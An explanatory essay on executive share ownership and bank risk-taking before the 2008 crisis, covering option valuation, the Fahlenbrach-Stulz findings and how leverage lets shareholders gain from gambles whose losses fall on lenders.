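# Executive share ownership and risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis

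## Why large stakes were expected to make bank executives careful

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, executives at American banks commonly owned shares in the banks they ran, and a few chief executives held stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many people found this reassuring because an executive with a fortune invested in a bank stood to lose it if the bank failed. Then Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose heads had two of the largest stakes, collapsed within six months of each other. Researchers have argued since then about whether this reasoning was wrong and, if so, why. The answer matters for any hazardous business whose leaders own part of it, including today's developers of the most capable AI systems.

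### What an executive owns and what a bank owes

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. Its holder receives part of any dividends and can sell the share at the market price. An executive receives restricted shares as pay and forfeits them under set conditions, usually by leaving too soon. A share option is a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise" price for a fixed term. Murphy (1999), in *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the field, found that large American companies set the exercise price of 95% of their regular option grants in 1992 at the market price on the day of the grant, and that most options ran for ten years. Executives usually have to wait for their options to vest, or become usable. A company might let a quarter of the options vest in each of the four years after the grant.

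Suppose an option's exercise price is $30. If the share price rises to $45, the executive can buy at $30, sell at $45 and keep $15. If it falls to $20 and stays there, the option expires worthless, and the executive would lose no more if it fell to $5. Options are therefore worth more when the share price swings more widely. An executive's equity stake here means all the shares, restricted shares and options the executive holds in the firm. Researchers describe a stake with two numbers. The dollar incentive, or delta, is how much the executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, so $50 million of plain shares gives a dollar incentive of $500,000. The volatility incentive, or vega, is how much the value of the holdings changes when the share price becomes more volatile.

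Banks differ from most companies in how much they borrow. Here is a very small one:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities | $100 million | Deposits and other borrowing | $95 million |
| | | Shareholders' money (equity) | $5 million |

Leverage is the degree to which a firm is funded by debt rather than its owners' money. This bank has $100 million of assets, funded by $5 million from shareholders and $95 million from lenders, so each dollar of equity supports $20 of assets. If the loans and securities gain 3% in value, the lenders are still owed $95 million and the shareholders keep the whole gain, which raises their equity to $8 million. If the assets lose 8%, they are worth $92 million, so the shareholders lose everything and the lenders are $3 million short. The shareholders don't owe that $3 million because limited liability caps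 their losses at the value of their shares. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) pointed out that limited liability moves this risk to the creditors, who charge for bearing it.

Real banks were more highly leveraged than the one in this example. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the official American inquiry into the crisis, which found that leverage at the five major investment banks was, on one measure, as high as 40 to 1 by 2007. At that level, a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe out a firm. Leverage at Citigroup, a commercial bank, rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 at the end of 2007.

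### How pay in shares spread

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners watching their own. Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with this passage and explained how the problem arises. A manager who owns the whole firm loses a dollar for every dollar of its money spent on a grander office. A manager who has sold 5% of the shares loses only 95 cents, and outside shareholders bear the rest. Managers bear less of the expense as their stake shrinks. They also have less reason to go to the trouble of finding profitable new ventures, which Jensen and Meckling thought was probably the more important effect.

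At large companies, chief executives' wealth rose and fell only slightly with that of shareholders. Jensen and Kevin Murphy calculated in 1990 that a typical chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. Murphy recalls in a memoir of their collaboration that this struck them as hardly enough to matter. They made the same complaint to business readers in a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, reprinted as *CEO Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy 2010). By the end of the decade, paying executives in stock was a standard remedy. Abowd and Kaplan (1999) wrote that agency theory, the study of people who act on others' behalf, predicted that such pay would align executives' interests with those of shareholders. Murphy called share ownership "the most direct link between shareholder and CEO wealth."

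Between 1987 and 1996, the value of the median chief executive's shares at the large financial companies in Murphy's survey rose from $1.3 million to over $11 million, although the median fraction of the company stayed near a tenth of one percent. Many boards also set targets for executives' share ownership, typically three to five times base salary. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010) that most bank chief executives had far exceeded such targets by 2006.

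Theory only partly explains why executives held such large stakes. Companies could grant ordinary options without recording an expense, and executives had come to like them because of a long bull market. Murphy and Jensen themselves later blamed the rapid growth in options largely on laws that Congress had meant to restrain pay. They had expected options to replace salary and bonuses, but companies added them on top. Many Wall Street firms had also changed from private partnerships into publicly traded corporations, which took greater and more varied risks, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry. The large stakes of 2006 are therefore poor evidence that anyone had designed them to make executives careful.

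Nor was alignment, to begin with, an argument about safety. The simple model in Murphy's survey makes this plain. A firm's value is *x = e + ε*, the manager's effort plus luck, and the manager's pay is *s + bx*, a salary plus a share *b* of the value. The best share for the owners to give is

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rσ²c″*),

where *r* measures the manager's dislike of risk, *σ²* the size of the luck and *c″* how steeply extra effort becomes more burdensome. The more the manager dislikes risk, and the more luck there is, the smaller *b* should be, because a larger share loads the manager with luck as well as with reasons to work. But the manager in this model chooses only how hard to work. The amount of risk is a given, so the formula has no bearing on whether a stake makes someone run a safer bank.

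Murphy gives two examples. In the first, a chief executive is considering a perk, such as a corporate jet, that is worth $1 million to him but would cost shareholders $100 million. He will buy it if he owns less than 1% of the company, whatever the dollar value of his holding. In the second, he is considering a risky project that is slightly profitable on average. The larger his holding in dollars, the more of his wealth depends on a single firm, and the more likely he is to refuse the project. Murphy counted this caution as a drawback of ownership, since shareholders with money spread across many companies would have wanted the project. At a bank, whose failure hurts depositors and taxpayers, it looks more like a virtue. Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe the hopeful view that large holdings lead bank chief executives to focus on the long run, pass up some risks that shareholders would have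 liked, and borrow less.

### The crisis, from 2007 to September 2008

House prices in the largest American markets began to fall in January 2007, the first decline since 1995, according to a timeline from Knowledge at Wharton. On February 7, the bank HSBC warned of unexpectedly large losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. CNNMoney's *Subprime crisis* (2008) notes that few paid attention. New Century Financial, one of the biggest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy on April 2. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held subprime debt, and a worldwide rush for safe assets followed. Money and Banking (2018) dates the first phase of the crisis from that day.

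Bear Stearns, an investment bank with about $400 billion of assets, told the Federal Reserve on March 13, 2008, that it did not expect to meet its obligations the next day. The Federal Reserve lent it $12.9 billion through the bank JPMorgan Chase on March 14, and Bear Stearns accepted a takeover by JPMorgan on March 16, according to Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions*. JPMorgan agreed to pay $2 a share and raised the price to $10 eight days later, according to Benefits Canada.

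Officials and bankers spent a weekend in September 2008 looking for a private rescue of Lehman Brothers and found none. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. According to the Minneapolis Fed's chronology, Bank of America announced the same day that it would buy Merrill Lynch, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion on September 16. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* called the crisis avoidable and listed breakdowns in corporate governance among its causes, along with excessive borrowing and risk-taking.

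### Five premises between a stake and caution

The step from "this executive owns a great deal of the bank's stock" to "this executive will keep the bank out of ruinous danger" feels short. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. **Size.** The stake is large beside the executive's other wealth.
2. **Shape.** The executive's loss in a disaster outweighs the gain from running the risk.
3. **Reach.** The disaster would hit wealth that the executive has not yet cashed out or hedged.
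4. **Belief.** The executive sees the risk.
5. **Freedom.** The executive can hold back without losing the job or the market.

Whether a stake is large depends on its share of the executive's total wealth. Murphy estimated that an option with a market value of $17.60 would be worth $7.80 to a moderately risk-averse executive with half of their wealth in the company, $3.57 to one with three quarters, and $1.62 to one with nine tenths. The same risky asset is worth much less to an executive whose wealth is concentrated in the company. Murphy notes that data on what executives own outside their firm are unavailable, so researchers tend to compare the stake with a year's pay. Pay can be a poor guide to wealth, because someone who has drawn a banker's salary and bonus for twenty years may have substantial savings.

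Even an executive with everything in the bank may find a gamble attractive if the possible gains are big enough. Limited liability adds to the attraction because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Taking a gamble whose gains go to shareholders and whose worst losses fall on creditors, taxpayers or others is called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling argued that no one would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner-manager had put in $10,000, because that owner would take long-shot gambles, keeping most of the winnings and leaving most of the losses to the lenders. A bank chief with $100 million at stake has far more to lose than that owner, but the bank may be just as thinly capitalized.

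A bank's collapse cannot touch money that its executives have already taken out by selling shares or collecting bonuses. After Bear Stearns and Lehman fell, press reports largely assumed that the executives had lost their fortunes too, and commentators concluded that pay could not have been much of a problem. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann rejected this "standard narrative" in *Paid to Fail*, arguing that the executives had been selling shares regularly for years. Counting only what executives held on the last day leaves out the money they had already received from sales and bonuses.

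Fahlenbrach and Stulz explain that, in theory, chief executives with more at stake should have taken on fewer of the positions that later went bad, but only to the extent that they thought those positions risky in 2006. They add that if investors were rewarding growth in subprime business, a chief executive might have feared that keeping the bank out would lead to dismissal or a lower share price, even where staying out would have served shareholders in the long run.

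An invented case shows how easily the argument tips. An executive has $100 million in bank shares and $20 million elsewhere. The bank could adopt a strategy with a 95% chance of adding $10 million to the stake and a 5% chance of destroying it. On average that pays $4.5 million, so a person indifferent to risk would go ahead. Suppose, though, that the executive judges outcomes by the proportional change in total wealth, which economists express with logarithms and regard as a fairly mild dislike of risk. Refusing scores zero. The gamble scores 0.95 × ln(130/120) + 0.05 × ln(20/120), or about −0.014, and the executive refuses. Now change one thing at a time:

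| What changes | Score of the gamble against refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.014 | Refuse |
| Size: $100 million elsewhere, not $20 million | +0.012 | Accept |
| Shape: a gain of $15 million, not $10 million | +0.022 | Accept |
| Reach: half the stake already sold, so gain and loss both halve | +0.012 | Accept |
| Belief: the executive puts the chance of ruin at 1% | +0.061 | Accept |
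| Freedom: refusing costs $2 million in lost pay | +0.003 | Accept |

The conclusion needs all five premises because any single change is enough to reverse the decision. The numbers are close to the point where the decision changes, however. An executive who disliked risk much more would refuse in every row, with a relative risk aversion of 3 (one of the values in Murphy's calculations) instead of the 1 that the logarithm implies. The premises therefore hold by degrees, and a stake can make an executive more cautious without making them cautious enough to refuse.

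When a bank fails despite its chief executive's large stake, the failure is evidence against the premises as a group but does not show which one was wrong. This is true even of bad luck, since a shock the executive did not foresee is a failure of the belief premise. If the executive foresaw the shock but could not avoid it, the freedom premise failed. If the executive knowingly took the risk as a bet worth making, the problem lies in the size, shape or reach of the stake. These cases look alike from outside. Lehman's bankruptcy filing would have been the same whether its chief executive, Richard Fuld, thought the firm was safe, thought the odds were good, or thought investors would punish him for shrinking it. But the cases need different remedies. Making executives hold their shares for longer corrects a problem of reach but does not help an executive who cannot see the danger.

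### Failing to prevent risk and adding to it

People who discuss the banks of 2008 often confuse the claim that large stakes failed to prevent ruinous risk with the claim that they increased it. A few well-documented bank failures are enough to establish the first claim, at least in those cases. To establish the second, one has to compare banks whose chief executives held large stakes with otherwise similar banks whose chief executives held small ones.

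Fahlenbrach and Stulz report "some evidence" that banks did worse in the crisis when the chief executive's incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests, and "no evidence that they performed better." The lack of a visible benefit is a problem for the view that large stakes make executives careful, but it does not prove that the benefit was zero. Only the finding of worse performance suggests harm, and that evidence is limited. The stakes may have restrained executives a little while a stronger influence pushed them toward risk, and a list of failed banks cannot rule this out.

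## What the main study of bank chief executives found

Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured what the chief executives of nearly a hundred American financial firms stood to gain or lose at the end of 2006, then looked at which firms did worst over the next two years. Their paper circulated from August 2009 and appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in January 2011. When a World Bank blog held a debate on bankers' pay a year later, both sides used its results to support their arguments.

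### Putting a number on a stake

For plain shares the dollar incentive is simply 1% of what they are worth. Options need a formula, because an option usually gains less than a dollar when the share gains a dollar. Most researchers use the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, with Robert Merton's adjustment for dividends. Core and Guay (2002), in *Estimating the Value of Employee Stock Option Portfolios and Their Sensitivities*, give it as:

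Option value = *S e^(−dT) N(Z) − X e^(−rT) N(Z − σ√T)*

where *Z* = [ln(*S/X*) + *T*(*r − d + σ²/2*)] / (*σ√T*).

Here *S* is the share price, *X* the exercise price, *T* the years the option has left and *σ* the expected volatility of the share's yearly return. The interest rate on government debt, *r*, and the dividend yield, *d*, both enter in logarithmic form. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two more quantities follow from the formula:

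- The dollar incentive of one option is *e^(−dT) N(Z) × S/100*.
- Its volatility incentive, for a rise of one percentage point in *σ*, is *e^(−dT) N′(Z) S√T × 0.01*, where *N′* is the height of the normal curve.

Suppose an executive holds 1 million shares and 500,000 options. The share price is $40, the exercise price is $30 and the options expire in five years. Volatility is 25%, the interest rate is 4.7% and the dividend yield is 2%. *Z* is then about 1.03 and *N(Z)* about 0.85. Option holders don't receive dividends, which reduces this figure by about a tenth, so each option gains about 77 cents when the share price rises by a dollar.

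| Holding | Value | Gain if the share price rises 1% | Gain if volatility rises from 25% to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million shares | $40.0 million | $400,000 | not counted |
| 500,000 options | $7.2 million | $154,000 | $95,000 |
| Total | $47.2 million | $554,000 | $95,000 |

For small changes in price, the 500,000 options behave like 384,000 shares. If the bank has 100 million shares outstanding, the executive in effect owns 1.38% of it and gains $13.80 for every $1,000 that shareholders gain. At a bank with a billion shares at the same price, the dollar incentive would still be $554,000, but the percentage ownership would be only 0.14%. Fahlenbrach and Stulz used both measures and got different results with each.

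The table marks volatility gains from shares as "not counted" because the study measured these gains from options alone, as most researchers do. The study acknowledges that shares in a highly leveraged bank are somewhat like options, so this method might understate the executives' exposure.

A new disclosure rule required most of the firms to list every option grant their executives held. Five firms, including Bear Stearns and Lehman, had 2006 fiscal years that ended too early for the rule to apply. For these five, Fahlenbrach and Stulz used Core and Guay's shortcut, which groups old grants into two batches and infers each batch's average exercise price from the profit available on it. Core and Guay had checked the shortcut against complete records for 228 chief executives, and it captured more than 99% of the variation in their dollar and volatility incentives. It is least accurate when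 many options are "out of the money," with an exercise price above the share price. At the end of 2006, that was true of only 12% of the bank chief executives' options.

### The banks and the stakes

Fahlenbrach and Stulz began with 132 financial firms in ExecuComp, a commercial database of executive pay. They removed asset managers, pure brokers and others that did not fit their idea of a lender, which left 98. Three of those had changed chief executive and reported no holdings, so most of the figures cover 95 firms. The sample ranges from regional lenders to Citigroup and includes the big investment banks, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the government-sponsored mortgage company Fannie Mae, but not AIG. The 95 firms had $12.3 trillion of assets in total, but the median firm had $15.5 billion.

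These firms looked sound on the official figures. None lost money in 2006. Regulators judge a bank partly by its Tier 1 capital ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The average ratio in the sample was 9.7% and the lowest was 5.73%, against a required minimum of 4%. By December 2008, other firms had bought twelve of the 95, and six more had gone bankrupt or otherwise lost their stock exchange listing.

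The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006, about eight times that year's pay. A fall of an eighth in the value of the holding would have cancelled a year's earnings. The mean was much higher, at $87.5 million, because a few stakes were enormous. Twenty-one exceeded $100 million, and these were the largest:

| Firm | Chief executive | Stake at the end of fiscal 2006, in millions of dollars | Multiple of the median stake |
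|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | James Cayne | 1,062 | 30 |
| Lehman Brothers | Richard Fuld | 911.5 | 26 |
| Merrill Lynch | Stan O'Neal | 349 | 10 |
| Countrywide | Angelo Mozilo | 320.9 | 9 |
| Corus Bankshares | Robert Glickman | 281.1 | 8 |

About 90% of the average stake was unrestricted shares and options that the executive could already exercise. So bank chiefs were holding most of this wealth by choice, which Fahlenbrach and Stulz thought was hard to reconcile with the idea that the typical chief executive knew a crash was likely.

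The median bank chief gained $468,000 when the share price rose by 1%, or $10 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained. Murphy's figure for the heads of large American companies in 1996 was $4.36 per $1,000. By the usual standard, bank chiefs' interests were unusually close to their shareholders'. The volatility incentive was modest, at $53,100 for the median executive. Cash bonuses varied a great deal, with a median of 0.9 times salary and a mean of 2.8 times.

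Judging by the size of their shareholdings, these chief executives are a good group in which to look for caution, although their wealth outside the bank is unknown.

### Larger dollar stakes went with worse results

Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated what a shareholder would have earned by holding each bank's stock from July 1, 2007, to December 31, 2008. If another firm bought the bank or the exchange delisted it, they assumed the proceeds were held as cash until the end of the period. They then used regressions to estimate how returns varied with each characteristic of a bank, holding the other characteristics in the regression constant.

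They first tested each measure of pay or ownership on its own. Next they combined several measures and added three controls: the bank's stock return in 2006, its market value, and its book-to-market ratio, which is the accounting value of shareholders' equity divided by its market value. Finally they added the Tier 1 capital ratio. Investment banks did not report that ratio, so this last step excluded them and also tested whether the result depended on firms such as Bear Stearns and Lehman.

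| Measure at the end of 2006 | On its own | With controls (88 firms) | With Tier 1 ratio, no investment banks (77 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar incentive | −0.078 (1%) | −0.062 (10%) | −0.079 (5%) |
| Percentage ownership | −0.025 | −0.036 | −0.049 |
| Volatility incentive, in dollars | −0.013 | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| Volatility incentive, as a share of the stake | +0.030 (10%) | +0.022 | +0.023 |
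| Cash bonus divided by salary | −0.010 (5%) | −0.003 | +0.014 |

A negative number means that banks with more of the thing measured had lower returns. The percentages in brackets are significance levels. At the 10% level, a number at least that far from zero would occur in no more than one sample in ten if there were no relation. Numbers without a bracket are not significant even at the 10% level.

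Only the dollar incentive keeps its sign and significance throughout. It enters as a logarithm, so its coefficient of −0.062 applies to proportional differences. Doubling the dollar incentive went with returns about 4.3 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz report the result for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the executives differed. That increase multiplies the dollar incentive by 4.7 and went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower.

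This difference arose during a general collapse in bank share prices. The median price among the banks whose trading records the study followed fell from $35.58 at the end of 2006 to $14.72. A one-standard-deviation difference in the book-to-market ratio was associated with a gap of about nine points in returns, so the dollar incentive mattered roughly as much as how cheaply investors had been valuing the bank. The regression with controls accounts for only a fifth of the variation in returns.

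Banks' accounting results followed much the same pattern as their share prices. To calculate return on equity, Fahlenbrach and Stulz added up each bank's profits and losses from July 2007 to September 2008 and divided the total by its equity at the start of that period. A dollar incentive one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on equity 10.5 percentage points lower, or 11.2 points lower when investment banks were excluded. Return on assets, which is the same profit divided by total assets, was 0.77 points lower; the sample average was 1.13%.

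Percentage ownership did not predict stock returns. Its coefficient was always negative, but in the regressions with controls it reached significance only for the two accounting measures, and only once the investment banks had dropped out. In that smaller sample, one standard deviation more ownership went with a return on assets 0.52 points lower. (The text of the paper has "higher" at this point, but the coefficient in its table is −0.004.)

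Options and cash bonuses, which took much of the public blame, showed no robust relation to how banks fared. Banks whose chiefs had larger cash bonuses did worse in the simplest regression, but the pattern vanished after controlling for market value and book-to-market ratio. Where the volatility incentive was related to performance, banks with more of it did slightly better.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the stakes of the next four best-paid executives at each firm. Considered separately, those stakes had no relation to performance, which suggests that the chief executive's stake accounted for the main result.

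They then looked separately at the 54 firms that received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's bank rescue fund. They found no statistically significant difference between these firms and the others, but the test was weak because each group had so few banks. For return on equity, the coefficient on the dollar incentive was −0.086 among firms that took no rescue money and about −0.020 among those that did, a gap that could be due to chance.

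### What the executives did with their own shares

Owning shares in December 2006 would not have restrained a chief executive who planned to sell them by the following summer. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore examined the trades that company insiders must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, and found records for 88 of the 95 chief executives.

The study found that bank chief executives sold few of their shares in 2007 and 2008. In every quarter but one, they sold around 2% of their holdings, and fewer than half of them traded in any given quarter. The exception was the quarter in which Lehman failed, when those who traded sold almost 10% on average. New stock grants roughly replaced the shares the executives sold, so their total holdings hardly changed.

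An executive can also keep the shares and hedge them, for instance by buying a contract that pays out if the price falls. Insiders in the United States have had to report such contracts since 1996. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for the common types and found none among the chief executives in the sample. Some executives may have hedged without reporting it, but there is no sign that hedging was common.

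The 80 chief executives whose losses could be estimated held an average of $61.5 million in shares at the end of 2006. They lost an average of $31.5 million, all but $2.7 million of it on shares they had not sold. The median loss was far smaller, at $5.1 million, and at least one executive gained $13.6 million. About 70% of the options granted before 2007 were out of the money by the end of the period.

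The average loss is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out losses after an executive left the job. The largest loss in the paper's table is $368.4 million. That figure fits the fall in value of Cayne's roughly 5.9 million Bear Stearns shares, from $152.48 each at the end of fiscal 2006 to $89.65 when he stepped down as chief executive in January 2008. Bear Stearns collapsed two months later. At the $10 a share JPMorgan eventually agreed to pay, the same holding would have lost more than $800 million.

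These records bear on the reach premise. Most bank chiefs did not cash out before the crash, at least in 2007 and 2008. The records begin too late to show what they had sold during the boom.

### Did they act for their shareholders?

To explain both findings, Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with more at stake took risks that others did not, because those risks "looked profitable for shareholders." The risks then turned out badly, which surprised the executives and lost them money. If they had knowingly been enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, they would have sold their shares before the losses came.

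Banks whose chiefs owned more shares did not do better on any measure that Fahlenbrach and Stulz tried. This is strong evidence against one popular account of the crisis, which holds that bank chiefs had too little in common with their shareholders and would have behaved better if they had owned more shares.

It is harder to show that the crash surprised the executives. An executive who never imagined a crash would have kept the shares, but so would one who saw a 5% chance of ruin and accepted it for the probable gain. Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, similarly distinguish failing to see in time that the crisis was coming from being unaware that a large loss was possible. Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves mention that some executives may also have kept their shares for fear of being sued for insider trading.

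A more basic problem is that the regressions measured how banks fared, which is only a rough guide to how much risk the banks had chosen. A bank heavy in mortgages and a bank heavy in oil loans might have been equally risky in 2006, but only the mortgage lender would have looked reckless by 2008. Stulz, defending the banks in the 2012 debate, argued that a bad outcome does not reveal how much risk someone took beforehand, and this applies equally to his own regressions. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, measured risk in advance, from the past behavior of financial firms' share prices, and found it almost unrelated to the size of insiders' stakes.

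Stock returns also cannot fall below −100%, so they don't measure how much a bank's failure harms people outside the bank. A bank whose shareholders lose everything gets the same score whether its creditors recover everything or lose billions.

The main result depends, too, on measuring stakes in dollars. Dollar incentive is percentage ownership multiplied by the bank's market value, and the regressions with controls already include market value. One might expect the two measures to give the same answer. They differ because of how the volatility incentive enters alongside them:

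- In the dollar regression, the volatility incentive is in dollars as well. The comparison is between chiefs who would gain equally from extra volatility but have different amounts riding on the share price. Roughly speaking, one has more plain stock.
- In the percentage regression, the volatility incentive is a fraction of the stake. The comparison is between chiefs with the same mix of shares and options, one of whom has more of everything.

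If this is right, the percentage coefficient should be close to the sum of the two dollar coefficients, and it is. With controls, the dollar coefficients sum to −0.037 (−0.062 + 0.025), and the published percentage coefficient is −0.036. Without the investment banks, they sum to −0.049 (−0.079 + 0.030), the same as the published percentage coefficient.

The percentage version is arguably the better test of whether a bigger stake makes a bank safer, because it measures how returns differ as the whole stake grows. In that version, doubling the stake was associated with returns about 2.5 percentage points lower, with a 95% range from roughly 7 points lower to 2 points higher. The estimate is too uncertain to show that larger stakes did harm, but even the favorable end of the range is a small benefit in a period when the typical bank lost more than half its value. The result is also only a correlation,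 and large stakes may have belonged to banks that were riskier for other reasons.

The finding on options depends just as much on the choice of measure. Luo and Song kept much of the same design but replaced the volatility incentive with the dollar value of the options. They found that banks whose chiefs held more options took more risk, failed more often and performed worse in the crisis, and that the effect came from options the executives could already exercise. Shareholdings made no difference. An option deep in the money is worth a lot, but its value barely responds to volatility, so the two teams ranked chief executives quite differently. The volatility measure alone is not enough to conclude that options were harmless.

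The study also leaves out the boom years, when banks built up their mortgage positions. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured stakes at the end of 2006 and returns from July 2007, when New Century had already gone bankrupt. They got similar results when they measured returns from January 2007 or for 2008 alone, but those periods also miss the boom. If a bank made money on risky bets for four years and lost money in the fifth, the study would show only the loss, even if shareholders who had held the stock from the start still came out ahead.

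In *Lucian Bebchuk’s Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, Bebchuk argued that the study tested the wrong theory. Critics like him objected that executives could cash in on short-term results that later reversed, and that pay was tied to what shareholders received but not to what went to bondholders and other providers of money. They had never said that bank chiefs owned too little. Comparing large stakes with small ones does not test the first objection, because two executives with equal stakes may have very different freedom to sell. He noted that worse results at banks whose chiefs held larger stakes are what the second objection would predict.

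Stulz came close to conceding the point about bondholders and other outsiders. He wrote that risk can be excessive because shareholders themselves would be better off with less of it, and that better governance, including better-designed pay, can fix this. Risk can also be excessive when it benefits shareholders but endangers the rest of the financial system, and he thought better governance would not help in that case. Giving a chief executive more shares does not discourage this second kind of risk and may well encourage it.

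## Why shares in an indebted bank can reward risk

A gamble can, on average, make a bank poorer but its shareholders richer, because the bank's lenders, or whoever has promised to repay them, bear some of the losses. An executive with a large stake shares in the shareholders' gain, so the stake is a reason to gamble as well as a reason to be careful. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how much the bank owes and what else the executive owns.

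### A share as an option on the bank's assets

Take again the bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95, and suppose the debts fall due in a year. Because of limited liability, owning its shares is like owning a call option, a right to buy the assets for 95. With assets *A* and debts *D*:

- Shareholders receive max(*A* − *D*, 0).
- Lenders receive min(*A*, *D*).

The shareholders' part and the lenders' part always add up to *A*, so anything that raises the shareholders' part without raising *A* must lower the lenders' part. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú (2018), in *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*, trace the comparison with options to work that Black and Scholes and Merton published in 1973. In 1976, Jensen and Meckling, and separately Galai and Masulis, argued that debt gives shareholders a reason to make a firm riskier.

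The option formula from the previous section can measure how strong that reason is. Let *S* be the value of the bank's assets, *X* its debts and *σ* the volatility of the assets. Assume that *S* is 100 throughout and that interest and dividends are zero.

| Debts due in a year | Value of the shares at 5% volatility | Value of the shares at 10% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 95 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

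Doubling asset volatility raises the value of the heavily indebted bank's shares by more than a quarter, at the lenders' expense. It does not raise the value of the other bank's shares, because that bank's assets have almost no chance of falling below 50 and its shareholders would therefore bear any losses themselves.

The usual measure of executives' incentive to increase volatility leaves out the effect of leverage. Wagner and colleagues (2017) built measures that include it and found that stock alone can give executives substantial incentives to take risk. Only these measures explained how much risk American financial institutions took with their assets before the crisis.

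### A losing gamble that pays shareholders

Now offer the bank with debts of 95 a gamble that turns its assets into either 110 or 85, with equal odds.

| | Refuse | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average if the bank gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 110 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Lenders' part | 95 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Shareholders' part | 5 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

On average, the gamble reduces the bank's value by 2.5, but the shareholders gain 2.5 because the lenders lose 5. If it fails, the assets fall by 15 and the shareholders bear only 5 of that loss. If failure left assets of 40 instead of 85, the shareholders' results would not change, but the lenders' average loss would rise from 5 to 27.5.

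Lenders who expected this would charge for it. To receive 95 on average from a bank that was going to gamble, they would have to demand 105, because they would get 105 if the gamble succeeded but only 85 if it failed. The shareholders would then keep 5 or nothing, an average of 2.5, and would wish they could have convincingly promised not to gamble. Such a promise is hard to make convincing because a bank can change its investments once it has the money. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2008) places the temptation after the bank has collected funds from bondholders and depositors.

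Insured depositors have no reason to charge for the bank's risk, because they get their 95 whether the gamble succeeds or fails. The insurer pays 10 if it fails, or 5 on average, and the shareholders keep their gain unless the insurer's premium rises with the bank's risk. Merton showed in 1977 how to value such a guarantee as an option too. The guarantor pays max(*D* − *A*, 0), which is the payoff of a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price, on the bank's assets with the amount of the debt as that price. Riskier assets make the guarantee more valuable.

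An expected rescue has a similar effect on lenders who have no insurance. When JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve financed the purchase of Bear Stearns's troubled assets. Lenders who had expected such help had less reason to ask for higher interest, though nobody can directly observe how many expected it. The evidence on formal insurance is mixed. *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) reports that banks with formal insurance had larger bank-specific swings in share price before the crisis but did not perform worse during it.

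### When an executive would refuse

The main objection to the argument so far is Murphy's point that an executive with a fortune in one firm will refuse risks that diversified shareholders would like.

Suppose the executive has a stake worth 5 and other wealth of *w*, and scores outcomes by the logarithm of total wealth, as in the first section. Refusing scores ln(*w* + 5). The gamble scores ½ ln(*w* + 15) + ½ ln(*w*). Doubling both scores and removing the logarithms, the executive accepts if

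*w*(*w* + 15) > (*w* + 5)²

*w*² + 15*w* > *w*² + 10*w* + 25

*w* > 5.

The executive takes the gamble only if he or she has more wealth outside the bank than in it. This is true for a fortune of any size, because the gamble either triples the stake or wipes it out. An executive with $100 million in the bank would take it only with more than $100 million elsewhere. If the executive's relative risk aversion were 3 instead of 1, the other wealth would have to be about five times the stake. In this example, a stake deters an executive when it is most of his or her wealth, and a smaller share is enough to deter a more cautious one.

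Leverage moves the threshold. Here is the same gamble at banks that all have assets of 100 but owe different amounts:

| Debts | Equity before | Equity after | Average equity after | The executive with logarithmic scores accepts if other wealth exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 30 or 5 | 17.5 | Never accepts |
| 90 | 10 | 20 or 0 | 10 | Never accepts |
| 95 | 5 | 15 or 0 | 7.5 | 1.0 times the stake |
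| 97 | 3 | 13 or 0 | 6.5 | 0.43 times the stake |

An executive with two thirds of a fortune in the bank would refuse the gamble at debts of 95 and accept it at 97.

The objection is also wrong to compare the executive with a diversified shareholder, because the board's alternative to giving its chief executive more shares is a chief executive with fewer. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú point out that someone on fixed pay gains nothing when a risky project succeeds and loses future pay if the firm fails. Such a person turns down even risks that would be good for the firm. Suppose an executive has $20 million outside the bank and a job worth another $1 million, which would be lost if the bank failed. At the bank with debts of 95, this executive refuses the gamble with no shares, accepts it with a stake between about $1.3 million and $16.7 million, and refuses it with a larger stake. More shares can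 therefore make an executive bolder or more careful, depending on how many the executive already has.

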